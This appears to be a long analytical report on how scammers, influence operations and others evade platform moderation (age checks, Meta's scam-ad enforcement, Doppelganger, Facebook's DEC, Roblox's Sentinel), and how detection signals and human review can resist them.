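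All these numbers are counts of what analysts found and checked, not estimates of how much material is in circulation. They can rise because more material exists or because analysts look harder. Some separate evidence suggests that harm is growing. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026) reports that Report Remove, a service that helps children get explicit images of themselves blocked, had by early October received more reports of faked or manipulated images than in all of 2025.

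Platforms need classifiers to find such pictures before anyone has listed them, as Steinebach points out about any new abuse material. Once a reviewer has confirmed a picture and listed it, every service that uses the list can detect copies by matching. But a classifier's score is much weaker evidence than a match, because a match means that a person has already judged this picture or one very like it. The score is only an estimate, and the model must correctly judge both whether the picture is sexual and how old the person looks.

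Mistakes are also more serious here than with spam, because a wrongly flagged photo could lead to an accusation of a grave crime. Permitted photos vastly outnumber abusive ones, so even a low error rate would flag many of them, perhaps including family pictures from the beach. A platform can't responsibly act on such flags without human review. A model trained on photographs may also do worse on generated images, or on images from a generator released after the model was trained.

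A classifier for new material also can't identify who made a picture or stop that person from making another. The IWF therefore wants the law to require companies to build image generators that can't produce such material. This would help most with commercial tools, and less with models that people already run and modify on their own computers.

### A contest to detect deepfakes

The Deepfake Detection Challenge, which Facebook ran in 2019 and 2020, clearly showed that fakes from a new source are difficult to recognise. A deepfake is a video in which software has replaced or altered a person's face or voice. More than 2,000 people entered and trained models on a large collection of real and faked clips that Facebook had commissioned from paid actors.

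In results Facebook announced in June 2020, the best model on the public test set was right about 83% of the time. Facebook then tested the entries on a second set of videos withheld from contestants. Selim Seferbekov's model, which had ranked fourth on the public set, won on this one with about 65%. Contestants could adjust their models after seeing their public scores, which probably favored some techniques that worked only on those videos.

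Generators and detectors have both changed so much since then that the 65% figure doesn't show how well detectors work in 2026. The 18-point drop still matters to anyone buying a detector, because a product may score much lower on fakes from unfamiliar generators than on the familiar fakes behind its supplier's score, and an evader can choose which generator to use.

### Text inside pictures

People can also move words from a post into a picture, where a text filter can't read them. Facebook built a system called Rosetta that finds the words in an image and reads them with a neural network, so that other software can check them against the rules. In 2018 the company said it ran Rosetta on a billion public images and videos a day.

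Within days, followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory were trying to evade Rosetta, according to WIRED's *QAnon Is Trying to Trick Facebook’s Meme-Reading AI*. "Q", the movement's anonymous central figure, had linked to news articles about the system. Followers responded with memes and videos with distorted, obscured or reversed lettering, hoping that people could still read the text but the software could not.

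WIRED found no evidence that the tactic worked, and it was unclear whether the followers had seriously tested it. A meme that stayed online proves little, because Facebook might have read the text and found nothing to remove. The case is better evidence of how quickly people react to news about a filter. Still, there was some reason to think such attempts could succeed, because the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab had found that changing a picture's colouring or orientation could get it past the filter of the Chinese service WeChat. The system no longer detected the text in it.

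The episode also gives platforms an argument for secrecy, since nobody seems to have tried to defeat Rosetta before Facebook described it. But Tarleton Gillespie, who studies content moderation, argued in WIRED that attacks show designers where a system is weak, and that a company that shields its system from challenge may discover the weakness only when it matters most. If the followers' memes did fool Rosetta, Facebook could retrain it on them. Carl Vondrick, a computer scientist at Columbia University, estimated that retraining takes between a few minutes and a few weeks, but he expected attackers to respond.

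### Showing an age check someone else's face

Several platforms now estimate a user's age from a selfie or short video, which takes seconds and spares people from uploading an identity document. To evade the check, a child tries to pass as an adult, or an adult as a child, often by putting a different face in front of the camera.

Facial age estimates are uncertain even when the face is genuine. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, a service that admits everyone estimated to be 16 or over will admit about 25% of children who have just turned 15 and turn away about 25% of people who have just turned 17. Raising the threshold to 18 reduces the share of those 15-year-olds admitted to about 2%, but turns away about 75% of those 17-year-olds, who then have to prove their age in another way. Neither threshold stops a child who shows the camera a parent's face,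 because the model may correctly estimate the parent's age.

The chat service Discord introduced face checks in Britain in 2025 to comply with the Online Safety Act. That July, users and journalists showed that they could pass the checks with the face of a realistic video-game character. The usual defence is a liveness check, which tests whether a living person is in front of the camera, for example by asking the user to move. The character could apparently pass that too. These demonstrations did not measure how many children got past the check.

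Discord also let people who disagreed with the estimate prove their age with an identity document. That option is harder to fool with a picture of somebody else, but the documents can leak. In October 2025, the company disclosed that a breach at an outside supplier might have exposed photos of identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to appeal a decision about their age. In February 2026, Discord announced that it would also infer from account information whether a user was an adult, so that most people would not need to show a face or a document. It postponed the worldwide launch after users objected.

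Roblox, a gaming platform with many young children, made an age check compulsory for chat worldwide in January 2026. The check sorts users into age groups, which limit who can talk to whom. Children soon reported passing as older with drawn-on facial hair or photographs of adults. Some parents completed the check on a child's account, which put the child in an adult group. Roblox acknowledged that parents were doing this and said it was working on a solution. It also asks users to repeat the check if their behaviour doesn't fit their estimated age.

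Meanwhile, sellers offered accounts that had already passed the age check. This may be the more dangerous kind of evasion, because an adult who buys a child's account gets into a group meant to exclude adults. Repeating the check when behaviour on the account changes might help, but a better age model would not, since the buyer never shows a face.

Australia has put the strongest pressure on platforms. Since 10 December 2025, its law has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. The BBC described a 13-year-old who passed Snapchat's check in less than five minutes by holding a photo of her mother up to the camera. In January 2026, the Australian government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Many children evidently did not evade the first round of enforcement, or not immediately.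 But one child may have had several accounts, and the total leaves out children who kept theirs, so it doesn't measure how common evasion was.

In its guidance, the regulator advises platforms to combine several methods and to look for signs that someone has got around them. A 13-year-old who gets past a selfie check with someone else's face needs to do so only once, but using the account every day will probably leave other clues to their age, such as school friends and birthday messages. To use those clues, a platform has to analyse far more of every user's private life than a selfie reveals.

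## How do scammers and influence operations get past automated review?

Scam networks and influence operations have to get past a platform's checks every day, and they pay people to do it. They can test material before launching a campaign, keep spare accounts ready and treat removals as a business cost.

### What a budget buys

Advertisers quickly learn whether a platform approved their ad, and then how many people saw it and clicked. In November 2025 the reporter Jeff Horwitz submitted ads to Facebook and Instagram that offered a 10% return every week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. They began to go live within 20 minutes, according to his account in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, a collection of articles about Meta. Meta's software also offered ten AI-generated variants and proposed to spend his money on whichever did best. Horwitz declined,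 but a scammer could use the same feature to find which of the pitches that pass review works best.

Whether removals deter a scammer depends on how long an account has to survive to pay for itself:

break-even time = cost of a new account / profit per day while it runs

Horwitz paid resellers $30 or less to set up each account. If a scam ad earns $100 a day after paying for the ad space, a $30 account pays for itself in about seven hours. Even if the platform removes every account after one day, the scammer makes $70 on each and can buy another.

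Many operators keep spare accounts to replace those that are removed. Reset Tech, a group that investigates online manipulation, tracked several networks of dormant Facebook pages that operators used to run scam and political ads. It found that Meta removed the pages linked to one campaign but left the rest of the network intact, so the next campaign could use a page that nobody had reported.

### Broken assumptions

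Cloaking means showing a harmless page to the platform's checker and a different one to the user. The checker follows the link in an ad and finds a recipe blog, while a person who clicks the same link lands on a fake investment site. A more accurate classifier would not help, because it would correctly judge the recipe blog to be harmless. The platform has to see the page that users see, or learn about it from users who have seen it. Propellerfish, a consultancy that studied the Chinese ad market for Meta, found that technology firms there openly sell tools that disguise fraudulent ads as harmless ones.

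Platforms also block web addresses that have led to abuse, but an operator can move the same page to a new address with no bad history. DFRLab's *Doppelganger targets Ukrainian and French audiences via Facebook ads* (2024) describes a political ad that was online for only a few hours and linked to a site that had since disappeared. If platforms distrusted every new address, honest new shops would have trouble advertising.

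Detectors often trust an account with a long, clean history, on the assumption that its owner will keep behaving the same way. Someone who buys or hijacks the account gets that trust even though another person earned it. Operators can also build a clean history themselves, and Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) warns that scammers may not misuse an account immediately.

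Scammers also hijack accounts that people already trust. Reuters describes a Royal Canadian Air Force recruiter whose hijacked Facebook account promoted a cryptocurrency scheme. A former colleague lost C$40,000 because he thought he was talking to a trusted friend, and at least four others lost money. The recruiter estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports before it took the account offline. A filter might reasonably have passed her account on the first day, but that doesn't explain why it was still online weeks later.

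### What Meta's filters could not see

According to internal documents cited in the Reuters articles, Meta projected in late 2024 that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. Meta estimated in another document that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. That figure counts every showing, whereas the 159 million scam ads that Meta removed in 2025 are separate ads, each of which could have appeared many times or never, so the share of scam ads that Meta caught can't be calculated from these two figures.

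Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it included many legitimate ads, but he declined to give a corrected figure. The estimate covers illegal casinos and banned medical products as well as fraud.

Some of these ads got through because Meta did not know who was paying for them. Buying most ads required little more than an account with a name and a birthdate, which Meta often did not verify. In China, Meta sells ads mainly through 11 large agencies. These agencies share their accounts with smaller ones, which serve a changing set of clients. One Chinese company was among Meta's 200 biggest advertisers worldwide, but Reuters found that the address of its registered headquarters did not exist.

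In other cases, Meta's rules did not cover the scam. Police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples, and its staff found that only 23% broke its policies. The rest included fake concert tickets and job offers from people posing as big technology companies. Meta would have had to change its policy to catch these ads reliably.

### What Meta chose not to act on

The documents also describe advertisers that Meta's automated systems flagged but Meta did not ban. The company banned an advertiser only when those systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. If those estimates were accurate, about 900 of every 1,000 advertisers rated at 90% would be fraudsters, and Meta would ban none of them.

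A simple decision rule shows what such a threshold implies. Let p be the chance that an advertiser is a fraudster, H the harm of leaving a fraudster in place and W the harm of banning an honest business. A ban does more good than harm if

p × H > (1 − p) × W

The two sides are equal at p = 0.95 when W is 19 times H, so a 95% threshold makes sense if banning one honest advertiser is as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters alone. A wrongful ban can ruin a small business that depends on Facebook for customers, which is one reason to set a high threshold. But a company can restrict suspicious advertisers without banning them, for example by asking for identification or holding their ads until someone reviews them.

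Ads compete for space in an auction, and from 2024 Meta chose to charge likely scammers below the threshold a premium to win. This works like the costs in the spam game. If the price of a thousand views rises from $3 to $4, a scammer who earns $5 from them carries on, paying Meta more and making a smaller profit, while one who earns $3.50 gives up. Stone said that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue, which suggests that some scammers gave up.

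Meta also gave repeat offenders many chances. According to a 2024 document, it blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, and some big spenders collected more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts. These advertisers did not need to evade the filter, because Meta did not block them when it first flagged them.

Meta also let ads from the big Chinese agencies keep running after software flagged them. They stayed up until a person had checked them, which could take days or never happen. According to one document, the delay was "adequate for scammers to accomplish their objectives". Horwitz bought his test ads through smaller agencies that resold access to the big agencies' accounts, after telling them that he planned to break the rules. The ads reached more than 20,000 people. An earlier test had confirmed that Meta often shuts down flagged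 ads from ordinary accounts at once. The experiment can't show whether the filter missed his later ads or flagged them and Meta left them running until review, because an outsider would see the same result in either case.

Meta's handling of Chinese advertisers provides the clearest evidence that enforcement choices mattered. In the second half of 2024, a team dedicated to these advertisers cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's revenue from China. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new agencies, and by mid-2025 the share was back at 16%. Scammers may have changed their methods in the meantime, but such a quick fall and rise would be hard to explain by detection technology alone. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

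Revenue limited enforcement in other cases too. In early 2025, the team that vetted advertisers could not take steps that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of total revenue, though Stone said this was not a hard limit. That May, staff found 800 Chinese accounts that had run $28 million of violating ads in a month. They proposed closing only a few, which accounted for $2.8 million, because punishing the agencies behind the rest would have had "too high" an effect on revenue. Stone said that these numbers were not final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts.

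### Meta's answer

Meta says the documents give a selective view and that user reports of scam ads fell by 58% over 18 months. The drop probably reflects some real progress, but the number of reports also depends on how easy it is to make them. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not given users adequate tools for reporting scam ads (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

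Another outside check became less reliable in 2024. Japanese regulators were judging Meta by searching for scams in its Ad Library, a public database of ads. Meta's staff worked out the most common searches, ran them repeatedly and deleted the scam ads they found. Stone points out that this removed the ads from the platforms as well. But the results of those searches no longer showed how common scams were in the rest of the library.

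In March 2026, Meta announced AI systems that consider text, images and context together to detect people who impersonate celebrities and brands. Considering context helps because a celebrity's photo is harmless in most ads but suspicious in an ad for a get-rich-quick scheme. The systems look for signs such as misleading profile descriptions and false associations with a public figure. Other systems look for links to imitations of legitimate websites. Meta's announcement doesn't give the new systems' recall or false positive rate. Better detection would raise some scammers' scores above the threshold for a ban, but it would not change what happens to those who remain below it.

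Meta also plans to get 90% of its ad revenue from verified advertisers by the end of 2026, up from 70%, and says the rest will come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops. Its total revenue in 2025 was more than $200 billion, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Almost all of it comes from advertising, so the unverified 10% would be worth about $20 billion, which is more than the $16 billion Meta had projected from scams and banned goods. The plan's success therefore depends on whether Meta exempts the right advertisers.

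Verifying advertisers in only a few countries shifts some scam ads to other countries. In Meta's tests in places that made verification compulsory, such as Taiwan, it immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29%. But many scammers had asked to advertise in several countries, and Meta's software automatically showed the blocked ads more often in the countries where they were still allowed.

The Commission's investigation found that millions of scam ads had received billions of views in the EU. It also concluded that Meta had failed to introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that post such ads in bulk. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said that it had removed 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams. The company can still respond before the Commission decides whether to fine it. The investigation began in April 2024, and the findings don't include a separate test of the systems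 that Meta announced in March 2026.

### The operation that kept coming back

Doppelganger is a Russian influence operation that has run since 2022. It copied the websites of European newspapers, filled the copies with articles meant to weaken support for Ukraine, and bought Facebook ads to bring in readers. By the end of 2022, Meta had traced it to two Russian companies, one of them the Social Design Agency, and had removed 703 pages. The operation later imitated *The Washington Post* and Fox News. In August 2023, Meta called it the most "aggressively persistent" Russian operation it had seen since 2017, The Record reported.

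In *No Embargo In Sight*, Bouchaud, Faddoul and Çetin measured how many of the Doppelganger operation's ads got through Meta's review. They linked ads in Meta's Ad Library that were copies, translations or rewordings of one another, which grouped a campaign's ads even if each came from a different page. They found 3,826 Doppelganger ads that had run in France and Germany between August 2023 and March 2024. Meta had approved all of them and later acted against fewer than 20%. The ads' combined reach was 38 million accounts, though this total counts a person again for each ad they saw.

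Meta gave a more favourable picture. As Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova (2025) point out in *Influence by Design*, Meta showed five of the operation's ads in its threat report for early 2024 and said that automated systems had blocked four before anyone saw them. The two accounts are compatible, because the first study could count only ads that ran. If Meta blocked four ads for every one that ran, its recall was 80%, and the operation still got 3,826 ads through by submitting about 19,000. Five examples picked by Meta can't establish the true ratio, but they show why even a good filter may not stop an adversary who loses almost nothing when an ad is rejected.

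Many of the ads that ran were not well hidden. Meta relied on advertisers to declare that an ad was political, which triggered an identity check, and Doppelganger did not declare its ads. *No Embargo In Sight* also looked at 293 undeclared political ads in France that named President Emmanuel Macron and found that Meta had caught 16.3% of them. Even when Meta caught a political ad, it did not always apply the decision to exact copies.

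*Influence by Design* used perceptual hashing to search Facebook ads for cartoons from the Social Design Agency's leaked files, and found 76 of them in 360 ads. The agency published 68% of these cartoons within a week of drawing them. But if each ad contained one cartoon, 284 ads reused a picture that had already run. Meta could have blocked many of those with simple image matching if it had identified the first copy soon enough. In November 2023, it approved 34 more copies of one ad over a weekend.

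### How Doppelganger adapted

The agency's staff looked for ways past Facebook's filter. In notes from a June 2024 meeting, they wrote that political ads had become impossible in Germany but that there were "loopholes" in France, Italy and Poland. They wanted to find out what percentage of a text could be political before Facebook rejected it. They also discussed replacing links to copied news sites with pictures of celebrities and other material that looked non-political. Around the same time, researchers noticed ads that disguised key phrases with lookalike characters.

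These notes partly support Meta's claim that its defences were lowering the operation's quality. Meta had reported that blocking web addresses drove Doppelganger to less convincing ones, and an ad with no link and hardly any politics is probably less persuasive than a fake article in a familiar newspaper. But removals cost the agency little. Screenshots from mid-2022 show it used at least 170 fake accounts and paid $48,000 for 74,000 clicks, about 65 cents each. *Influence by Design* estimates that Meta earned roughly another $330,000 from the operation's ads after the EU imposed sanctions on the agency in July 2023, assuming ad prices had not changed since 2022.

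Exposure could even help the agency. Its staff collected press coverage of Doppelganger for a report on their own work. They also calculated their project's share of the false stories that European fact-checkers debunked, and used the result to recommend expanding into Italy and Spain. A contractor that has to prove its worth to a client may welcome a threat report describing its work as large and persistent.

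The operation kept returning after each exposure. Check First's *Unchecked Political Ads* found at least 275 pro-Russian ads that Meta approved in May 2024, just before the European elections. The ads reached about three million accounts. Alliance4Europe's *Fool Me Once* found another 98 in July, though by the time the report came out, Meta had removed the pages that ran them or the operators had abandoned those pages. X acted more slowly than Meta. When Alliance4Europe reported the operation's posts on X in mid-July, 623 of the accounts were still online, and X had suspended only one of them by 23 August.

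By early 2025, a parallel operation called Undercut was spreading similar messages through AI-edited videos and images, along with real news screenshots taken out of context. A blocklist of fake news sites does little to stop a video that doesn't link to any of them. DFRLab's *Cross-platform, multilingual Russian operations promote pro-Kremlin content* (2025) notes that others have attributed Undercut to at least three sanctioned companies, again including the Social Design Agency.

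Companies that provide AI models can sometimes spot such an operation while it is still preparing its material. According to Recorded Future (2024), OpenAI attributed part of the Undercut activity to Doppelganger in May 2024. That October, OpenAI reported that at least 20 operations had used its tools. The agency's notes from June 2023 mention using ChatGPT to make memes and cartoons. Platforms can use such findings to connect campaigns that look unrelated, but the findings are weaker evidence that losing access to a model would stop an operation, since the agency also employed its own artists.

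Platforms have more time to catch an operation that has to build an audience. In the summer of 2025, an Iranian network began targeting English speakers with fake political scientists and a second set of accounts to amplify them. Meta says it removed them in the last quarter of the year, before the network had gained a real following. Doppelganger bought ads instead of building an audience, and one of them reached more than 4,000 Germans in a day for less than $100.

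## Which signals are costly for an adversary to change?

Doppelganger lasted because its operators could easily replace almost everything that Meta blocked, including wording, pages and web addresses. A detector lasts longer if it relies on something the adversary needs or can't easily replace.

*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes a phishing campaign that used hijacked accounts to message the owners' friends and trick them into revealing their passwords. Facebook filtered the predictable subject lines, so the phishers broke up the text with punctuation and pictures. Facebook then turned to other signals, including users' spam reports and the IP addresses (network addresses) that the messages came from. To get around the address checks, the phishers had to send their messages through proxies and hijacked computers around the world, which takes far more effort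 than adding punctuation. That campaign ended, though similar ones kept appearing.

Signals that are hard for an adversary to change lengthen the mutate phase of the attack cycle, when the adversary is looking for a way around the defence. But they often take longer to compute. Facebook's system could update its count of a link's appearances within 15 milliseconds, but needed up to a day to count how many different people had posted it. The phishing attack in Stein's graph lasted about 20 hours, so it could have ended before the second count was ready.

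### From wording to relationships

The table gives a rough ranking, starting with the signals that are cheapest to change.

| Signal | What the adversary must do | What keeps the cost down |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Rewrite the text | Language models rewrite it almost for free |
| Image details | Edit or regenerate the picture | Software can make any number of versions |
| Links | Move the page to a new address | A new address has no bad history |
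| Devices and phone numbers | Obtain more phones, SIM cards or proxies | Many accounts can share the same equipment |
| Payment methods and identity | Obtain another card or identity | Criminals sell stolen and invented ones |
| Account age | Wait, or buy an old account | A hijacked account is already old |
| Relations with other accounts | Get many real people to treat the account as genuine | A hijacked account already has real friends |

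Which signals are hardest to change depends on the attack. IP addresses helped against phishers but are useless against malware on a victim's own computer, because it sends messages from the victim's usual address. Stein and colleagues found that reports from recipients worked best against such messages.

Some of these signals are also becoming easier to change. A security firm cited in *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem* (Muncaster, 2026) says AI is making it much easier to run phone farms, which use large numbers of phones to imitate separate users. *Web fraud enters a new age* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that complete synthetic identities that can pass identity checks now sell for as little as $200.

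Whether a $200 identity requirement deters a scammer depends on how long the account survives. The scammer who paid $30 for an account and earned $100 a day broke even in about seven hours. If each account also needs a $200 identity, breaking even takes 2.3 days. The scammer then loses $130 if the platform removes the account after one day, but still makes $470 if removal takes a week. An identity check is therefore much more effective if the platform also removes accounts quickly.

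### What a verified account costs

Most platforms text new users a code to confirm their phone number. Sellers keep banks of SIM cards to receive these codes and charge for access. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) tracks this market. According to its *Methodology*, software collects prices and stock levels from several large sellers, then averages the prices, giving more weight to offers with more stock.

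Prices vary widely between countries. Over the year to July 2025, a verification code cost $4.93 on average in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute the high prices to expensive SIM cards and rules that require buyers to show photo ID. At these prices, codes for 1,000 accounts cost $260 in the US and $4,930 in Japan.

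The cost of a working fake account also depends on how often verification succeeds. The researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts and succeeded 21% of the time with one big seller but more than 90% of the time with another. If both sellers charged $0.26 per attempt without refunds, a working account would cost about $1.24 with the first and $0.29 with the second. Much of the difference in success came from the type of phone number. Virtual numbers are cheap, but they often carry data showing that they belong to a business service, and many platforms block them. A number from a physical SIM card is much harder to tell from an ordinary customer's.

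Verification codes for X and Instagram cost about $0.10 on average worldwide, compared with $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts display a phone number and therefore its country, so someone who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. The researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram, where someone can easily use an account registered in one country to pose as a user from another. They suspect that influence operations drove the increase, which is plausible, but the prices don't show who was buying.

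One SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, which lowers the cost per account. European police seized about 40,000 cards from a network linked to more than 49 million fake accounts, according to TechRadar's *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts taken apart*. That is over 1,200 accounts per seized card, though the network may have used other cards earlier.

These prices cover only the code. An account that looks established costs more. Surfshark (2026), which sells privacy software, found that the price rises with an account's age and its number of friends or followers. Buyers and sellers seem to value the same signals that platforms do.

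### Judging an account by its neighbours

Facebook's Deep Entity Classification (DEC) relies on relations between accounts. An adversary decides how many friend requests a fake account sends, but not how many its friends send. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) calls a property of the account itself, such as its age, a direct feature. It calls a summary of the properties of things connected to the account, such as the average age of its friends' accounts, a deep feature.

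DEC classifies an account in five steps:

1. It follows the account's connections to friends, groups, photos, devices and IP addresses, and usually goes one step further, for example to friends of friends.
2. It collects the direct features of these neighbours, using a random sample of up to 50 for each deep feature.
3. It summarises them with statistics such as the average, the spread and the number of different values, which produces more than 20,000 numbers for the account.
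4. A neural network condenses these into 32 numbers.
5. A set of small decision trees turns the 32 numbers into a score.

Facebook trained the two models on different labels. Human reviewers label accounts accurately, but they had labelled only 240,000, half of them abusive, which is too few to train a model on 20,000 features. The neural network therefore learned from about 32 million accounts marked as fake, hijacked, spamming or scamming based on user reports, simple rules or traces of known attacks, along with 260 million presumed harmless. In a checked sample, 90–95% of these approximate labels were right. The decision trees then learned from the human labels, and needed far fewer examples because the network had already reduced the features to 32.

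DEC does not use the direct features of the account it is classifying. In an earlier experiment, a spam model learned to rely on whether a user posted links, so it flagged almost everyone who did. Spammers could also have evaded it by putting the URL in an image.

The researchers tested DEC on accounts that had already passed Facebook's early checks. With the threshold set for 95% precision, it caught 50% of the abusive accounts. A version trained only on the approximate labels caught 22%, and a model that used only the account's own behaviour could not reach 95% precision at any threshold. But half the accounts in this test were abusive. If only 5% had been, DEC's precision at the same threshold would have been about 50%.

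The results from live use are therefore more informative. Over a month, reviewers found that at least 97% of the accounts DEC flagged were abusive. They also labelled 20,000 randomly chosen users a day and estimated that 3.8% of active accounts were abusive. Without DEC, the estimate would have been 5.2%, because it would have included the accounts that only DEC caught. DEC had therefore reduced abusive accounts by 27%. On a service with two billion users, the remaining 3.8% would be 76 million accounts.

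DEC used 0.7% of Facebook's computing power, but removing so many accounts saved more computing power than DEC used. DEC also cut the human work needed to review abusive accounts by 15–20%.

Before DEC, Facebook had seen adversaries adapt to new detection systems within hours. Xu and colleagues report no sign of adaptation to DEC, whose precision and effect stayed steady throughout the month. This is encouraging, but a month is a short time for an adversary who has to build up friendships, and all the researchers worked at Facebook. Their estimates would also have missed any account convincing enough to fool the reviewers.

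Adversaries could try to control the deep features by connecting fake accounts to one another. But a group with no outside friends looks suspicious, and if the group befriends ordinary users, the features then include data from people the adversary doesn't control. Hijacking a real account avoids much of this difficulty because the account keeps its owner's friends, though its devices and IP addresses may change. DEC also has less data to use when an account has few connections or is rarely active.

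### Patterns across a user's messages

Roblox's Sentinel looks for signs of grooming, in which an adult gradually wins a child's trust in order to exploit them. Each message may look harmless, so a filter that judges messages separately can miss the pattern. An adult can reword a message fairly easily, but can't groom a child without building a relationship.

Roblox's Sentinel converts each chat message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning (Roblox, 2025). It compares the embedding with two collections, one from users with a long, clean record and one of 13,000 examples from conversations that moderators judged to endanger children. The closer a message is to the second collection, the higher its risk score. Sentinel ignores messages that don't clearly resemble either collection.

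A user's average score would be easy to lower by sending more harmless messages. Sentinel instead uses skewness, which measures whether a few unusually high scores stand out from the rest. The standard formula is

skewness = average of ((score − mean) / standard deviation)³

Suppose two of a user's 100 messages score 1 and the others score 0. The average is 0.02 and the skewness is 6.9. If the user sends another 100 messages that score 0, the average halves to 0.01, but the skewness rises to 9.8. The padding that defeated word-based filters makes this user stand out more. Sentinel also corrects for the number of messages, so that users don't look risky merely because they write a lot.

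When a score is high, trained analysts investigate, and their decisions supply new examples. The analysts are essential because a child who asks a new friend an innocent personal question could also produce an unusual score. Version 2.0 shows reviewers why a case was flagged, according to ROOST, an organisation that shares open-source safety tools.

In the first half of 2025, Sentinel accounted for 35% of the child-endangerment cases Roblox detected and helped Roblox staff send about 1,200 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Roblox later said the share was nearly 70%, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST*. Like the proactive rate, this share excludes cases that nobody found, and it would rise if children reported fewer cases.

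Finding a pattern takes several messages, so Sentinel can't prevent the first contact. In August 2026, Australia's online safety regulator found that Roblox still allowed adults to contact children (Moon, 2026, *Roblox vows to make changes*). Restricting who can talk to whom would protect children even when Sentinel misses the pattern.

### Hiding the result

A platform can also keep an easily changed signal useful for longer by making it harder for adversaries to learn what it blocked. Bursztein recommends giving little feedback, delaying it and limiting how often anyone can test the system.

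Limits on testing make each test cost money. Suppose a spammer needs 3,000 test messages to find words that get past a filter, and the platform suspends each account after ten. The spammer needs 300 accounts, which would cost $78 at the average US price for a code and $1,479 at the Japanese price. Neither sum would stop a large operation, but $1,479 might deter a small one. Bursztein warns that such limits have also helped create the black market in accounts and IP addresses. That market was still growing in August 2026, according to DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026).

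A platform can also slow an attacker by delaying its bans. The simulated attacker that rewrote posts for 12 rounds needed the result of each round before it could start the next. If a platform issued bans only once a week, the same process would take 12 weeks, and the attacker would find it harder to tell which post had caused a ban. But the posts would do harm until the bans were issued.

According to Stein and colleagues, Facebook immediately hid suspected phishers' messages from the intended victims but still showed them to the senders, so that the block would not be obvious. This protection is temporary, because a phisher who gets no responses will eventually suspect something.

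Delayed enforcement can also help a platform measure its detector. Xu and colleagues explain that Facebook sometimes leaves a random sample of flagged accounts alone to see whether they go on to commit abuse. This gives a better estimate of precision, but it can expose users to harm, so Facebook doesn't do it for every type of abuse. A new detector may look much better in a small trial than after launch, because adversaries have little reason to adapt when it affects only a few accounts.

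### What these methods cost other users

Secrecy conflicts with users' right to an explanation. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons when they remove or demote a post or suspend an account, no later than the restriction takes effect. The platform must identify the rule and the facts it relied on, and disclose any use of automation. Hiding someone's posts without telling them also counts as a restriction. Platforms must also describe their moderation rules and tools in their terms, so any rule they enforce has to be public, though they can keep its exact threshold secret.

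The law exempts deceptive, high-volume commercial content, so platforms can block ordinary bulk spam without explaining why. The exemption may not cover a political influence operation, and it wouldn't cover a groomer's private messages. An honest user whom the platform mistakes for a spammer may also never learn that there is a decision to appeal.

A platform may also be unable to give a useful explanation. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that DEC's reasoning is hard to understand, even for its engineers. Telling users that their account "looked fake" gives them almost nothing to contest. A full explanation, if one were possible, might reveal information about the user's friends.

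Judging people by their connections can punish them for what others do. An adversary could use a group of fake accounts to befriend someone and make that person look suspicious. DEC reduces this risk by ignoring friend requests that the person hasn't accepted, and a single bad connection isn't enough to trigger it. Users can also ask for human review. Even so, at 97% precision, three million of every 100 million accounts DEC flags are mistakes. People who share a phone or an internet connection with an abuser may be more likely to be wrongly flagged.

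Facebook removed users' own age, gender and country from DEC to make it fairer. The researchers found no significant difference in performance between the groups they checked, but warned that differences could appear after retraining. DEC can still get some of the removed information from the details of users' friends, because people tend to have friends of a similar age from the same country.

Signals that are hard for an adversary to change usually require more personal data, too. A word filter needs only the post, but DEC collects hundreds of features from each of hundreds of neighbours, most of whom have done nothing suspicious. Sentinel analyses more than six billion chat messages a day to find a very small number of dangerous conversations. End-to-end encryption prevents a company from reading messages, so a service that uses it couldn't run Sentinel on its own servers.

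## What do human reviewers add, and what happens when they are cut?

DEC learned from accounts that people had labelled, and Sentinel flags cases for trained analysts to investigate. Companies have twice tried to manage with less of this human work. In March 2020, YouTube and Facebook sent their reviewers home because of the pandemic, and in 2026 Meta began replacing reviewers with language models.

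### What reviewers do

Reviewers' most valuable contribution against an adaptive adversary may be noticing abuse that no model has learned to recognise. When the same odd phrase appears in three unrelated complaints, a classifier gives each post a low score, but a reviewer can ask what the phrase means and search for it elsewhere.

Reviewers can also use context that the classifier never received, such as the replies to a post, a seller's other listings or a colleague's knowledge of local slang. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), CyberWell, a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, argues that coded language, wordplay across languages and jokes can make hateful posts look harmless to a system without enough context. CyberWell also expects language models to free reviewers for complex cases.

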